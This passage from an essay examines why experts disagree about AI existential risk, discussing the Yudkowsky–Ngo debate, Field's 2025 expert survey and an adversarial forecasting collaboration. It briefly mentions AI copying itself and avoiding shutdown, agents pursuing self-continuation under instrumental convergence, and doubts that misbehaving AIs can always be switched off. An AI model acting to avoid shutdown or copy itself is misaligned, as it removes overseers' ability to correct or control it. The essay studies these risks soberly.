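P(*T* | *E*) / P(*R* | *E*) = P(*T*) / P(*R*) × P(*E* | *T*) / P(*E* | *R*)

This rule doesn't depend on when people learned *E*, so an ideal reasoner would give old evidence full weight. The result does depend on the rival. If *R* is ordinary common sense, it also predicts that people pick up money they find in the street, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the evidence hardly favours the theory. Yudkowsky had a different rival in mind, a world in which minds might have turned out quite differently, with organisms that love rolling down hills. The same evidence strongly favours the theory over that rival.

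Ngo worried that people, who are not ideal reasoners, can easily persuade themselves that their theory implied an answer they already knew. Yudkowsky replied that he allowed for this by being less confident than he would be about thermodynamics. He said a person lost in a forest should still try to work out which way is north without waiting for a theory of forests. He added that there are only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it worse that the theory had produced no new predictions about either.

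John Wentworth tried to supply one in the comments. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another by several routes, and some routes use up energy. If a bacterium spends its resources well, it should be possible to give each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Suppose turning *A* into *B* uses a unit of energy and turning *B* back into *A* uses none. If both reactions run at once, the values must satisfy

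*v*(*A*) + *v*(energy) ≤ *v*(*B*) and *v*(*B*) ≤ *v*(*A*)

Together these imply that energy is worth nothing or less, so a cell that needs energy should not run both. Wentworth had not checked whether bacteria behave this way. He said an exception would probably reveal some unknown purpose, which led another commenter to ask what could count against the theory. He answered that an exception with no hidden purpose would count strongly against it.

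Even a success in bacteria would leave a large gap, because it would not show what training does to a neural network. A later reply from Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), has the same gap. He suggested that people wrongly put probability theory in the same category as Newton's theory of gravity, which astronomers used to predict the position of Neptune before anyone had identified it as a planet. The dispute with Ngo, however, was about whether trained AIs will behave as the mathematics describes. That is a claim about the world, like Newton's, even though Yudkowsky is right that theorems aren't tested by observation.

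Yudkowsky predicted that a large network trained until it could solve many novel problems would tend to assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and use them to divide limited resources between competing plans. Researchers can test this prediction on existing systems. If it held, they would have a good reason to take his argument more seriously, though they would still have to find out which outcomes the network valued.

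Yudkowsky's record gave Ngo a further reason for caution. Yudkowsky had long argued about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses each improvement to make more. Developers then obtained impressive abilities without it, by using more computing power. Yudkowsky said his argument was still correct about what happens once an AI is capable enough, but that something simpler had happened first. Ngo replied that the argument had depended on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make it less relevant, and that the argument about expected utility might depend on one too. Ngo's point seems right, and it applies to any theory that people use to forecast a technology. The theory can be true but not apply to the machines that people build, as Dewey feared would happen with MIRI's mathematics.

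Soares suggested during the conversation that the two men might disagree about what people can justifiably conclude from particular observations, and that this could be why Yudkowsky was so much more confident. If so, new facts about AI would not settle their dispute until they agreed on which facts counted as evidence.

### A survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a graduate education or professional experience in machine learning. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average ratings for five of the statements were as follows.

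| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

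The safety researchers were the most inclined to think existing methods can produce AGI, and the most worried. Academics were mostly doubtful about existing methods, as were the respondents to the AAAI's survey. This fits the idea that the kind of AGI people expect affects how dangerous they think it is. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of 1/7 (3.57 is 25/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

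Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Answers within each camp tended to go together, but he illustrated the camps with the most strongly correlated statements, which makes the division look sharper than it is. Across the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100) and so don't fit neatly into either camp.

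Respondents who knew less about safety research were also less worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AIs more capable than their overseers, 15 per cent thought people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Only 21 per cent of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same aims, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that scepticism about the risks may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

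He emailed roughly 1,090 people and about 10 per cent replied, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The survey also had no question about whether making AGI safe would require a theory of intelligence.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people with opposing views much longer to persuade each other. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a project from April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts on AI or related fields. The concerned participants were all experts in these fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

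For eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

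The groups also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only 1.2 percentage points.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why cruxes are so hard to find. Suppose both sides give some finding the same probability *p*. Call the concerned side's estimate of the risk *c*₁ if the finding occurs and *c*₂ if it doesn't, and the sceptics' estimates *s*₁ and *s*₂. Each side's present estimate, *C* or *S*, must be the average of its two later ones, so the average gap afterwards is

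*p*(*c*₁ − *s*₁) + (1 − *p*)(*c*₂ − *s*₂) = *C* − *S*

which is the gap they started with. The finding may move both sides a long way, but they can expect it to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is.

The two groups made similar forecasts on some questions. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

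Rosenberg and colleagues connect these differences to broader outlooks. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

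*Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what optimists and pessimists said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, covering existential risk, jobs and human relationships. It found that they disagreed mainly about causes, forecasts and what intelligence and control are, and much less about morality. This supports the idea that people's conceptions of intelligence matter to the dispute, but the study covers only the reasons people gave on one programme and doesn't explain why they hold their views.

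### Which came first

A researcher's commitment could lead to a view about safety, the view could lead to the commitment, or both could come from the researcher's training, employer or funding. In Field's survey, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Learning about the idea may have worried them, or worried people may have read more about it. A safety fellowship could also have attracted worried people and then taught them the term. The correlation is weak, since familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

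Field also ran an experiment that could in principle separate these explanations. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None had a clear effect on people's beliefs. Only 87 respondents continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so a small effect could have gone undetected. A few minutes of reading is also very different from years of training in a field.

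The adversarial collaboration can't separate the effects of profession, social circle and connection to the funder, because the two groups differed in all three. One reader asked whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they do, that trust may be a general commitment that leads to their view of AI. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may have adopted them to defend a view they already held.

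Another reader offered an innocent version of the second explanation, in which anyone who predicts something unprecedented needs a theory of why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can point to the record. A third replied that this doesn't make the theory any more likely to be true, and that the concerned had more to lose by changing their minds, because they would have to stop believing their work was of historic importance.

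Researchers' training doesn't fully explain their views on AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and all three spent decades building systems that nobody could fully explain. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun has put the risk of an existential catastrophe below 1 per cent.

Hinton's case also suggests that an employer may influence what researchers say more than what they think. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but the language models of the early 2020s convinced him it might come much sooner. He was particularly struck that many copies of a digital model can share what each has learned, which brains can't do. Google still employed him when he reached this view. He left in May 2023 so that he could discuss the dangers without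 considering the effect on the company.

Others changed one belief and kept another. Yudkowsky told Ngo that AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games by playing against itself, and the wider success of neural networks had shifted his views a lot. But he still concluded that alignment is extremely hard, and he and MIRI kept that conclusion when they gave up looking for a theory and called for a halt. Ngo went from doubting agent foundations to supporting it after he saw a different use for it. Evidence can change a researcher's expectations about AGI or choice of research without changing their conclusion about safety. These are prominent people describing their own reasons, and they may not be typical.

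Funding is the hardest influence to measure, because it can produce agreement without changing anybody's mind. A funder that favours one approach will fund people who already believe in it, who will then produce most of the evidence. Open Philanthropy may have had this effect in 2017, when it gave OpenAI far more money than it gave MIRI.

Researchers could learn more by asking students about minds, evidence and risk before they choose a field, and again after they change jobs or funders. If students' ideas about minds usually changed before their views on risk, that would suggest that commitments help shape those views. Rosenberg and colleagues have also proposed checking whether people who trust long theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately than those who don't. Most of their own questions will have answers in 2030, but they are unsure how much accurate forecasts about 2030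 should increase trust in forecasts about 2100.
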